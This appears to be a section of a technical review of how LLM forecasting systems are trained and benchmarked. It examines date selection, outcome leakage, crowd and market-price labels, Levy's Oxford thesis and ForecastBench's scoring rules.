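Halawi and colleagues drop every date after the resolution, which leaves two dates for this question. The crowd's probability was about 0.70 on both, so its Brier score for the question is 0.09.

The dates are even more concentrated near the start for longer questions. For a question open for a year, they fall on about days 3, 11, 34, 112 and 364. For a question with the average window of 70 days, they fall on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69, and four of the five remain if it resolves after the average 42 days. Across the dataset, 86% of the dates remain, or 4.3 per question.

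Halawi and colleagues decided against spacing the dates between a question's opening and its resolution. That would have kept all five dates, but they would have leaked the answers to deadline questions. Their rule loses 14% of the dates but uses only information available on the day the question opened.

This holds when the recorded close is the original one, but it can fail when the date has been overwritten, as appears to have happened with the question about Donald Trump's NFTs. That question opened on 1 November 2023 and resolved Yes on 12 December. With a close at the election in November 2024, the schedule would give three usable dates, on about days 3, 11 and 35. With the recorded close of 12 December 2023, it gives five, the last of them one day before the resolution. Because the recorded close is also the resolution date, the formula in effect becomes the rule that Halawi and colleagues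 rejected.

The prompts also include the question's close date, so the overwritten date reaches the model directly. For example, a close date of December 2023 on a question about whether an event will happen "before the 2024 presidential election" strongly hints that the event happened early. Developers who use this schedule need to save the close date when a question opens, or reconstruct it from the deadline in the question's text.

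### Choosing training examples with the crowd's help

The Berkeley system combines forecasts from GPT-4 with forecasts from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues trained further. To get training examples, they ran two language models on past questions with different prompts and different sets of articles, up to 16 times for each question and date. Each run produced a chain of reasoning and a probability. They kept a run only if it met two conditions:

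- its probability had a better Brier score than the crowd's
- its probability was within 0.15 of the crowd's

They then averaged the probability with the crowd's and used this average and the reasoning as the training target. Of 73,632 runs, 13,253 passed. To save money, they trained GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent.

The first condition uses the outcome, since a forecast beats the crowd's Brier score exactly when it is closer to what happened. On its own, this condition would favour bold guesses that happened to be right, so the second condition and the averaging are meant to prevent overconfidence. With the limit of 0.15 and the averaging, the target can differ from the crowd's forecast by at most 7.5 percentage points, always in the direction of the outcome.

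The distortion is small when the crowd is unsure. Suppose the crowd is at 60%, and the model's runs give 50% and 70% equally often. If the answer is Yes, the 70% runs pass and the target is 65%. If it is No, the 50% runs pass and the target is 55%. With a calibrated crowd, the average target is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.61, which is one point too high.

When the crowd is at 97%, the two outcomes are no longer treated equally. If the answer is Yes, a run must give more than 97% to pass. If it is No, anything from 82% up to just under 97% passes. Suppose the model is cautious and gives 98% in one run out of ten and 90% in the others. Out of 100 such questions with one run each, 97 resolve Yes and supply about 9.7 passing runs, while three resolve No and supply about 2.7. So 22% of the selected examples come from questions where the crowd was badly wrong, although these are only 3% of all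 the questions. The average target is still 96.6%, close to the crowd's 97%, because each target averages the run's forecast with the crowd's. The reasoning isn't corrected in this way, so the model is trained on far too many arguments for doubting a near-certain event.

A crowd probability of 97% may also mean that the answer is already public. If the model's articles report the result, a run that gives 99% is correct and should pass. But if the search missed the news, a reasonable forecast of 70% fails both conditions, while an unsupported 99% passes both. The limit of 0.15 can't prevent this overconfidence because it applies to the distance from a crowd that has read the news.

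The same thing would happen on a large scale if a developer used late snapshots in the filter. Suppose the crowd was at 60% on the forecast date, but the snapshot is from a month later, when the crowd was at 97%. A run with a sensible forecast of 62% would fail, and only runs with near-certain forecasts would pass. This is an exception to the rule that late labels are mostly harmless, because the filter removes the runs whose forecasts were appropriately uncertain. The Berkeley filter apparently compares each run with the crowd forecast for the same retrieval date, which avoids the problem except where the news had already come out.

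The further training improved the system's Brier score slightly, from 0.186 to 0.179. Without either the further-trained model or news articles, the score was 0.206. Halawi and colleagues found that the system was well calibrated on the whole, and that most of its remaining error on the validation set (the questions they used for tuning) came from too much caution near 0 and 1. They suspect that the safety training of the underlying models caused this. The filter's excess of doubtful reasoning might also contribute, and their results can't separate the two causes.

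### How close the system came to the crowd

On the test set, the system scored 0.179, the crowd 0.149 and the weighted average of the two 0.146. The improvement of 0.003 over the crowd is small, and Halawi and colleagues caution that their standard errors, also about 0.003, are probably too low because they treat several forecasts of one question as independent. Without news articles or further training, the weighted average scored 0.150, so any improvement over the crowd seems to have come mainly from the articles and the training.

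The gap between the system and the crowd depends on the date. On the validation set, the system beat the crowd on the first three dates and lost on the last two. On the test set, the crowd was ahead even on the first three dates, scoring 0.161 to the system's 0.185. If we again assume that the first three dates supply about two-thirds of the forecasts, the crowd scored roughly 0.13 on the last two dates and the system roughly 0.17, so the crowd's lead grew from about 0.02 to about 0.04.

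Halawi and colleagues attribute the crowd's late lead to the system's caution, since the crowd moves close to 0 or 1 as the evidence becomes decisive, while the system holds back. Late dates also give the crowd more chances to learn the answer before the platform resolves the question. The fifth date is one day before the scheduled close, and a market can still be trading at 99% then because the outcome is known but its creator hasn't resolved it yet. Such a forecast gives the crowd an almost perfect score without any foresight. Measuring how much of the lead comes from these cases would require each question's news date, which the Berkeley dataset doesn't include.

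The system did best when Halawi and colleagues selected for its strengths by including only the first three dates, crowd forecasts between 30% and 70%, and cases with at least five relevant articles. On these cases, which make up 22% of all forecasts, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. A user could apply the same selection in real time, because all three conditions are known on the forecast date.

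### Where early resolutions still leak

Fixing the dates when a question opens doesn't remove every effect of early resolution. Halawi and colleagues calculate the final score by averaging over each question's dates and then over the questions. Each of the Starship question's two forecasts therefore counts for half of a question, while each forecast on a question that kept all five dates counts for a fifth. Forecasts on questions that resolve early can get up to five times the weight of the others, and deadline questions that resolve early resolve Yes. This weighting rewards a forecaster who leans too far towards Yes on the early dates, as does drawing equal numbers of snapshots from every question. The same weights apply to the system and the crowd, so neither has a built-in advantage, but their scores aren't quite what they would get by forecasting whichever questions are open on a given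 day. Zou and colleagues also weighted questions evenly when they trained FiD Temporal, and the model can learn to lean towards Yes from that training.

The choice of questions also leaks outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that for at least 3.8% of the Berkeley dataset, knowing that a question had resolved by January 2024 is enough to determine the answer. That would be about 35 of the 914 test questions.

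If 3.8% is close to the true share, the flaw can't have changed the main result much. If the system had exploited it fully and got a perfect score on all of those questions, its score on the rest would be 0.179/0.962, or 0.186. The crowd would still be ahead, by slightly more than before. Paleka and colleagues write that they have no proof such flaws inflated the published results.

The system could have learned to exploit this in training, even though the prompt gives the forecast date as today's date and so doesn't directly reveal that the question resolved by January 2024. Halawi and colleagues trained only on questions that resolved before June 2023, and they discarded any that opened before that date and resolved after it. A deadline question that opened in March 2023 with a December deadline is therefore in the training set only if the event happened by the end of May. A model trained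 on the outcomes of these questions would learn to associate distant deadlines with Yes, and would score better on the test set as a result.

The Berkeley filter limits the effect of the leakage, because it can move a target no more than 7.5 points from the crowd forecast. Training directly on outcomes has no such limit. Waiting until every deadline has passed, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, solves the problem but leaves fewer and older questions. Autocast instead suggests keeping the open questions and labeling them with the crowd forecast.

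### The AIA Forecaster and market prices

The *AIA Forecaster*, a stronger system from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, has since supported the Berkeley finding that a model can improve on the crowd's forecast without being better than the crowd. It runs several AI agents that search the news independently, and another agent resolves their disagreements. It then pushes the final probability away from 50% to correct for excessive caution, using a fixed formula instead of one fitted to the test questions. The Berkeley dataset had a minor role in the system's development, as one of the datasets on which the team tried fitting this adjustment. The fitted version did slightly worse on other questions than the fixed formula.

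To compare the system with market prices, the team collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. They left out markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, which reduces the problem of stale prices. They chose five forecast dates for each market, 1,610 in total, and apparently compared each forecast with the market price from the same date.

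But they spaced the five dates between the opening and the actual resolution, the method Halawi and colleagues had rejected. They recognised that the scheduled close and resolution dates can differ, and showed the system only the scheduled close. That keeps the resolution date out of the prompt, but an unusually early forecast date can still reveal that a market ended early.

The system probably didn't use this leak. Doing so would have required knowledge of the rule for choosing the dates, and the system's final adjustment isn't fitted to these markets. The rule still affects which forecasts are in the sample. Markets that ended early with a Yes supply as many forecasts as those that ran to the end, all from early days, so the sample contains too many early forecasts where the event was about to happen. A system that tends to give higher probabilities than the market on early days would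 look better than it is.

The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was 0.126. The weighted average with the lowest Brier score, 0.106, gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the system 0.33. To avoid testing the weights on the same data used to fit them, the team calculated each combined forecast with weights fitted to all the other forecasts. Those included the other four forecasts of the same market, but this can hardly have affected the score, because there was only one weight to estimate from 1,610 forecasts. The team also resampled the data 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for the system's weight, which was 0.12 to 0.47. If they resampled single forecasts rather than whole markets, the true uncertainty is greater.

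The system gave the opposite result on an easier set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that later sections cover. The system scored 0.075 alone, the market scored 0.097, and the two combined scored 0.079, so adding the market price made the system's forecasts slightly worse. With so few questions, the system's best weight in the combination could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

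A model can also appear to add information to a market price if its search results contain later news. The team checked for this and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every suspicious case raised the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, they ran this check on ForecastBench questions, not on the 322 markets where the combination beat the price. The improvement on those markets was 0.005, which is small enough that a few leaked results could matter.

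Testing on live markets rules out late news. In August 2025, the team ran the system nightly for a week on open markets, without showing it the prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets in the sample had closed. On these, the system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful with so few cases. This sample has its own selection problem, because any deadline market in it that closed before its deadline must have resolved Yes. The team didn't report results for combining forecasts with prices on the live markets, so the only evidence of a gain from combining them comes from the backtest.

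## An Oxford experiment with market prices as labels

The Berkeley projects used crowd forecasts to select training examples or mixed them with outcomes. In his University of Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained language models on market prices alone. He reports that small models trained this way came closer to Polymarket's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, did. In October 2026, a year after finishing the thesis, he added a note answering readers who thought one of its examples showed leakage.

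### The set-up

Levy wanted to avoid the noise in outcomes, so he used market prices as estimates of the true probabilities. He downloaded the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and used each question's current price as its label. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, a language model with web access, wrote a short summary of the relevant news for each question. The model being trained reads the question, the resolution rules and the summary, but not the price.

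Levy trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 16 times, and a program scored every answer. Training then made the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely. Each model went through the questions once, and Levy used its answers to the last 128 as the validation results.

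The score is the negative cross-entropy between the price *m* and the forecast *f*:

m ln f + (1 − m) ln(1 − f)

The score is highest when the forecast equals the price. If the price is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores −0.50, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 and a forecast of 90% scores −1.86. Levy set a floor of −5 because a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% could otherwise score minus infinity.

### A test on arithmetic problems

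Before using real events, Levy tested whether a model learns better from probabilities or from outcomes. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. In the first, the label was the correct answer. In the second, he treated the answer as a percentage chance, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. In the third, he rewarded the model only for writing its answer in the right format.

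After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% of problems right, and the one rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. The models trained on coin flips averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs. Levy concludes that noisy outcomes were usually worse than no useful labels.

Part of this disadvantage may come from the training method. Levy's version of GRPO takes the difference between each answer's score and the group average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can change the probability that a model learns to report. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the answers in each group differ only slightly. After the division, a Yes pushes the forecast up as hard as a No pushes it down. Since Yes comes up more often, the forecast keeps rising past 60%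 towards certainty. Without the division, a forecast trained on the Brier score settles at 60%, where the upward pushes are more frequent but weaker, so they balance the downward ones (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6).

In effect, the division makes the model learn something close to the median label instead of the average. The median outcome of an event with a 60% chance is 1, but the median of several prices scattered around 60% is about 60%. The flaw therefore hurts training on outcomes much more than training on probabilities. Levy writes in his note that he regrets not correcting the flaw and that it weakens his results on outcomes.

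Those results include models that answered 50% to everything after training on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes. But Ye and colleagues trained on the outcomes of only 1,028 events, without the division, and their model's Brier score on later events, summed over each question's possible answers, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Their model has 106 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that training on outcomes would have worked for Levy's small models.

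The arithmetic test also favors probability labels more than real forecasting would, because its labels were exactly right, while a market price is only an estimate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, since prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. The arithmetic test measures what a model gains from the lower variance, but not what it might lose from the bias.

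### Agreement with prices

The main results are average scores against market prices. Higher is better, so −0.3 beats −0.6.

| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | Not trained |
| 50% on every question (calculated) | −0.693 | – |

These scores measure agreement with market prices, not accuracy on outcomes, so a model that correctly disagreed with the market would lose points. The last row isn't from the thesis. It follows from the formula, assuming natural logarithms, and shows the score for answering 50% to every question. Claude did only slightly better than that, and the untrained Qwen models did much worse.

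A model that starts so far below −0.693 can improve a lot by avoiding extreme answers. In a set of 128 questions, replacing about 34 answers that score −5 with ones that score −0.3 would account for the whole gain of the 1.5B model. If Levy's program applies the formula literally, an answer of exactly 100% scores −5 even when the price is 99.4%. Some of the gain could then come from learning to write 99 instead of 100.

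The trained models may also have learned the typical price. If the average price was 15%, a model that answered 15% to every question would score −0.42, about the same as the trained 1.5B model. Levy doesn't report the average price or the score of a constant forecast. He found that model size made no difference after training, which could be because the short summaries limited all the models equally, as he suggests, or because they all learned the typical price.

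The Qwen models did beat Claude on this measure, but they were trained on 384 questions from the same market, with prices from around the same time, and Claude was not. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the trained models. The results also vary between runs. The 7B model's average of −0.406 comes from two runs and has a standard deviation of 0.275. If the standard deviation describes the spread between those runs, one ended near −0.21 and the other near −0.60, roughly Claude's level. However, Levy's text gives a narrower range of −0.48 to −0.3 for all the trained models.

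Imitating prices could still be a good way to learn forecasting. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave several AI forecasters the same Polymarket questions with and without the price. Hiding the price worsened their Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times more than any training effect the team measured. A model that could reconstruct the price from news alone would therefore have been much more accurate. This reasoning applies to open questions, but at least one of Levy's questions was already over.

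### A question whose deadline had passed

Levy prints one question in full to show how a bad summary can mislead a trained model: "Israel x Iran ceasefire broken by July 11?" Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote the summary on 6 October 2025, 87 days after the deadline. It described missile strikes on 24 June, the day the ceasefire began, and concluded that the market would have resolved Yes. The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

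Future strikes could no longer affect this market. The remaining 0.6% can only have reflected doubt about how Polymarket would rule on past events, or traders' unwillingness to tie up money for a tiny profit. The model had to work out from a news summary what had happened three months earlier.

Some readers took this for temporal leakage. Levy replies in his note that it isn't, because the forecast date is the day he collected both the summary and the price. Everything public by then was available to both the model and the traders. He chose the example because the summary was wrong, so the model failed "on an otherwise trivial question".

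Levy also searched the 1,024 summaries, a short and a long one for each market, for market prices. One contained the exact price, seven contained figures close to it, and ten contained outdated prices that were far from it. He counts the first eight as leaks, four in the short summaries used for the main results and four in the long ones.

A leaked price reveals the label, but four leaks can't explain the main results. Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512 = 0.039. That bound assumes an average over all 512 questions, but the validation results cover only 128. If all four leaks were among those 128, the bound would be 5 × 4/128 = 0.16. This is still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the trained models and Claude, and Claude read the same summaries.

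### What a decided market teaches

Levy is right about the dates. His labels are matched-time prices, so the model has no unfair advantage over the market, and late snapshots don't cause harm here in any of the three ways they otherwise can. If the model is later asked a question that the news has already settled, an answer near 0 or 100% will be correct.

But reading a known answer is a different skill from forecasting, and the main results don't separate the two. Suppose half the markets are decided and trade at 0.6%, while the other half are open and trade at 25%. A model that can't forecast at all, but reads the decided markets perfectly and answers 50% to all the open ones, would score −0.37, which is better than the trained 1.5B and 7B models.

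Training on decided markets may also hurt a model's forecasts on other questions. When a summary correctly reports the result, the model scores best by relying on it completely. A model with little training on open questions might then treat a confident remark in a news story as if it settled the question. Levy observes that even at the end of training, false information in the summaries consistently misled all the models. He doesn't test whether decided markets contributed to this.

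The thesis doesn't say how many of the 512 markets were already decided. Levy describes them as unresolved events, but a market can stay unresolved long after the answer is public, as this one did. Sorting by volume may also favour such markets. If volume is the total traded since a market opened, older markets, including those past their deadlines, have had the most time to accumulate it.

The scores are only weak evidence about whether the answers were already known. The highest possible score comes from reproducing every price exactly, and even that score is below zero unless all the prices are 0 or 1. For the 3B model to reach −0.305, the prices must have been fairly extreme on average. That score would be possible if every market traded at 9%, but also with the mixture of decided and open markets above. High-volume markets include many genuine long shots, so extreme prices alone don't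 show that the answers were known.

### A check that would settle it

Levy could start, without any training, by sorting the 128 validation questions into decided and open ones and reporting the scores separately. If the trained models beat Claude only on the decided ones, they learned to read summaries. Many of the markets that were open in October 2025 have since reached their deadlines, so he could also compare his models' old forecasts with the outcomes. To avoid favouring questions that ended early with a Yes, he should include only those whose deadlines have passed.

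The full check requires new training runs. Levy would first drop every market whose deadline or news date came before the day he collected the data. Deadlines are usually in the question's text, but finding news dates takes more work, which a later section covers. He would then retrain the models on the remaining markets. Because a smaller training set could itself hurt performance, he would also need to train a second group of models on the same number of markets, drawn at random from the original 512. Each group should have several runs because the 7B results varied so much.

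Finally, he would test both groups on markets that opened after the training data was collected, and score their forecasts against the outcomes. If the models trained only on open markets forecast better, then training on decided markets did harm. If the two groups do equally well, the decided markets did no harm to the forecasts, though they may still have inflated the published scores. The test would need many questions. If the two groups' Brier scores typically differ by 0.15 on a single question, the average difference over 900 unrelated questions has a standard error of 0.005.

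Afifi and colleagues already do much of this, although they train on outcomes instead of prices. They keep a market only if its price on the forecast date is between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded the ceasefire question, and all their test questions resolve after the training questions. The price filter also removes genuine long shots, and it can keep a market that is already decided if traders haven't reacted yet. They also set each forecast date by counting back 7 to 90 days from the resolution, so an early date can hint at a Yes.

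The results also show why scoring on outcomes matters. The trained model scored 0.254 without seeing the price, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25, and much worse than the market, which scored 0.189. Beating a leading model therefore meant very little here, and the same may be true of Levy's comparison with Claude.

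The filter in *Forecast-Dojo* is riskier. It removes events where the market already gave the eventual outcome a near-certain probability. Applied literally, it keeps the events where a near-certain market was wrong. If 97 of 100 markets priced at 97% resolved Yes, the filter would remove those 97 and keep the three that resolved No, so a model trained on the remaining events would learn to bet against strong favourites. A filter that uses only the price, or only the dates, avoids this problem.

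In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) train on open questions and have another language model grade the quality of the research and reasoning, so they need neither prices nor outcomes as labels. Any step that the grader finds relied on a leaked outcome gets the lowest possible reward. They then test on later outcomes. On 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026, their best model scored 0.147, compared with 0.193 before training and 0.134 for the market. The sample is small, but these scores measure forecasting in a way that Levy's don't.

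### Other models trained on prices

Few other studies train on market prices, and they take those prices from different dates. Levy uses the price on the forecast date. The takeover model described earlier uses a market-implied probability from seven days later and blends it with the outcome. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) trains models to predict how far a Polymarket price will move over a set period, such as an hour. Its labels are later than the inputs by design, because the model has to predict the later price. Decided markets would be easy examples here too, since their prices barely move.

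In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train a small model to correct the forecasts of larger ones. Its training targets for each question are the outcome and a histogram of the crowd's forecasts. On Metaculus, the histogram shows how far individual forecasters disagree. Polymarket has no such data, so they build the histogram by counting how often the price stood at each level between the market's opening and its close.

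This histogram mixes early uncertainty with late near-certainty, and if trading continues after the news, it includes prices from decided markets. The average price over a question's life can also be a biased label for a forecast made at the opening. In the earlier example of a deadline question with a constant daily chance, the price opens at 50%. If trading stops when the event happens, questions that resolve Yes have shorter price histories than those that resolve No, in which the price slowly falls. The mean price per question, averaged across all questions, is about 34%. The outcome target moves the model's forecast back towards 50%, but only part of the way.

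Even so, Dai and colleagues provide better evidence for crowd labels than Levy does, because they test on outcomes. They trained on questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Training on the crowd's forecasts as well as the outcomes consistently made the model better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Because they kept the outcome as a second label, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also recommends, their results don't show how well a model would do if trained on prices alone.

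## ForecastBench and the crowd value frozen before the forecast

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids backtesting by collecting forecasts and crowd probabilities while the questions are still open. Researchers then wait for the answers, an approach Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard.

### How a round works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of question. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Dataset questions are generated by a program from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records, for example whether an interest rate will be higher in 30 days than today. Only market questions have a crowd probability. The Forecasting Research Institute saves this probability on the day it draws the questions and calls it the freeze value.

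A new round takes place every two weeks. On the schedule that Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out, the round of 28 September 2025 has these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 September | FRI draws 500 questions and saves the freeze values |
| 28 September, 00:00 UTC | FRI publishes the questions |
| 28 September, 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
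| 12 October | FRI starts to score the forecasts |
| 17 November | New models join the main leaderboard |

The ten-day gap exists because the original design included surveys of human forecasters, which take that long to run. AI teams get only 24 hours to answer, which makes it hard to do so by hand. The snapshot date always comes before the forecast date, and FRI sets both by the calendar, so neither can depend on how a question resolves.

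Most entrants can see the freeze value. An earlier version of the paper, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), reproduces a survey page that showed members of the public "Last recorded value: 29.0%" under a question about deepfakes in elections. FRI gave the AI models in the paper the freeze value in some prompts and not in others. In autumn 2025 it split the results into two leaderboards. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get neither crowd probabilities nor tools. On the Tournament leaderboard, FRI gives its own models the freeze value, while outside teams receive it in the question file and can add anything to their prompts, including a live price.

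### Scoring a question that is still open

Some market questions take years to resolve, such as whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. The paper's rule gives forecasts on these questions a provisional score, the squared distance from the previous day's crowd probability. The score changes every night until the question resolves, when the outcome replaces the crowd probability. Karger and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution approaches.

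Suppose the freeze value is 0.40 and three entrants submit 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. A month later the crowd has moved to 0.70, but the question eventually resolves to No.

| Forecast | Provisional score (crowd at 0.70) | Final score (answer No) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.40, a copy of the freeze value | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The ranking reverses, but one case doesn't show that the rule is wrong. If the later crowd is calibrated, 70% of the questions to which it gives a probability of 0.70 will resolve Yes. Averaged over both answers at those rates, the three final scores would be 0.46, 0.30 and 0.21, in the same order as the provisional scores. Using a calibrated crowd's later probability as the label adds noise but no bias.

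Each of these averages is 0.21 above the provisional score because the provisional score leaves out the remaining uncertainty in the outcome (0.7 × 0.3). This does not change how forecasts rank on the question, but it makes all forecasts on open questions look more accurate than they are. An entry with many open questions will therefore look better than an equally good one whose questions have resolved.

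The rule does more harm when the crowd is wrong and stays wrong. If the true chance is 0.50 but the crowd stays at 0.60, a forecaster who submits 0.50 has a provisional score of 0.01 and one who copies the crowd has 0. Their expected final scores are 0.25 and 0.26, so the better forecaster is behind until the question resolves, which could take until 2035 for the banana question.

In effect, the provisional score rewards predicting where the crowd will go. A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd gets credit early if the crowd moves toward their forecast, and otherwise has to wait for the outcome. An entrant who knows nothing the crowd doesn't will do best by copying the latest price. This strategy is almost unbeatable in the first weeks, because the copier's penalty is only 0.0009 when the price has moved by three points.

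The rule also affects anyone who trains on ForecastBench's published data, as FRI encourages people to do. The resolution files have one field for the value a question resolved to and another for whether it has resolved. For an open market question, the first field presumably holds the latest crowd probability. A developer who ignores the second field would be training partly on crowd forecasts and mistaking them for outcomes.

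### The current rule

FRI no longer seems to count unresolved market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of FRI's public data and code, reproduces the human experts' published market score using only their resolved questions.

FRI changed its scoring method in 2025, but for a different stated reason. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that entrants in different rounds answer different questions, so plain Brier scores favour whoever gets the easy ones. They don't mention open questions. The new method may still be why those questions dropped out, because it needs an outcome. For a forecast *f*, an outcome *o* and the crowd probability *m* on the due date, the adjusted score on the Tournament leaderboard is

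(f − o)² − (m − o)²

A negative score means the forecast beat the crowd. FRI then adds back the average difficulty of all questions, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. The crowd probability on the due date is a matched-time price. FRI's nightly updates save it at the time, so nobody has to recover it later.

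If the crowd in the example was still at 0.40 on the due date, the three forecasts now score −0.12, 0 and 0.33. The crowd's later move to 0.70 does not affect these scores.

Counting only resolved questions brings back the surplus of early Yes answers. In the earlier example of 100-day deadline questions with a 50% chance overall, 29% have resolved after 50 days, all Yes. A forecaster who answered 70% to every question scores 0.09 on these, compared with 0.25 for the crowd. Once all the questions have resolved, that forecaster scores 0.29 and the crowd still scores 0.25. Subtracting the crowd's error doesn't fix this, because the crowd was right to say 50%. The old rule kept open questions in the average and would have put the crowd ahead from the start. Many real market questions have a fixed end date, so the effect on the leaderboard must be smaller than in this example, but it is greatest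 for new entries, which join after 50 days.

### Results with and without the crowd's forecast

In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model. With the same type of prompt, it scored 0.107 on market questions when given the freeze values and 0.133 without them. It scored 0.138 on dataset questions either way. Some of the market questions were still open, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with the later crowd rather than accuracy. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.074 on the market questions, and the general public scored 0.089.

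By autumn 2025, GPT-4.5 led the other models, including several newer ones, on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly copying the freeze values. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. Copying also hid progress. The best models' scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year on the Tournament leaderboard and by 0.036 a year on the Baseline leaderboard, where they had no crowd forecast to copy.

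The newest figures are from 11 August 2026 and use the Brier Index, which FRI adopted in March 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The table lists the market scores that Dominus reports, and the last column converts them back to the Brier scale.

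| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's models without the freeze value | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| FRI's models with the freeze value | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The freeze value itself | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The crowd probability on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI, the top AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The first two rows come from 30 pairs of runs in which the same model answered the same questions with and without the freeze value. The freeze value improved accuracy in 29 of the 30 pairs. Without it, the models did barely better than answering 50% to every question. Models that were given the freeze value still did worse than the freeze value itself, so on average their changes to the crowd's forecast made it less accurate. FRI's models use simple prompts and can't search the news, so these results are weak evidence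 about what stronger systems could do without a crowd forecast.

The pairs are better evidence of copying than a correlation, because a good forecaster who had never seen the price would also come close to it. An outside system that matches the price may have used the freeze value, a live price or its own research. Dominus acknowledges this and treats closeness to the price only as resemblance.

Dominus also tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the due date, although the analysis describes it as the price the entrants were shown, which was ten days older. The result is still poor against the freeze value, since 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a copy of it, which anyone could have submitted.

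#### AI systems and superforecasters

A market score is therefore most informative when it measures how much an entrant adds to the crowd's forecast. On this measure, Cassi AI's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that Cassi's system was the first AI system from a named team to rank above superforecasters on market questions. FRI cautions that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

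The superforecasters and the AI systems have no questions in common. The superforecasters answered theirs once, in July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, because the comparison works only if crowds were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. The superforecasters also worked over nine days, so some of their forecasts may be older than the price FRI compares them with. An AI team, by contrast, can look up the live price on the due date. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions.

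### What prospective recording costs

The most obvious drawback is the wait for questions to resolve. A model that entered the round of 31 August 2025 appeared on the main leaderboard on 20 October, when only the shorter questions had resolved. Dataset questions have horizons of up to ten years, but the paper's results stop at 180 days. Dominus counts 57 of the 90 market questions in the July 2024 survey as having a final outcome more than two years after the survey. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism of the benchmark as a whole, because its resolved questions are mostly dataset questions with short horizons.

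Scores also change as questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the crowd hadn't changed. The index fell because the pool of resolved questions had become harder, which raised the average difficulty that FRI adds back. Comparing an April index with an August one would therefore be misleading.

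A backtest gives results immediately. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), agents forecast events that have already happened as if from a past date, researching them in an archive. This design brings back the risk of leakage from articles written after that date and from the model's memory.

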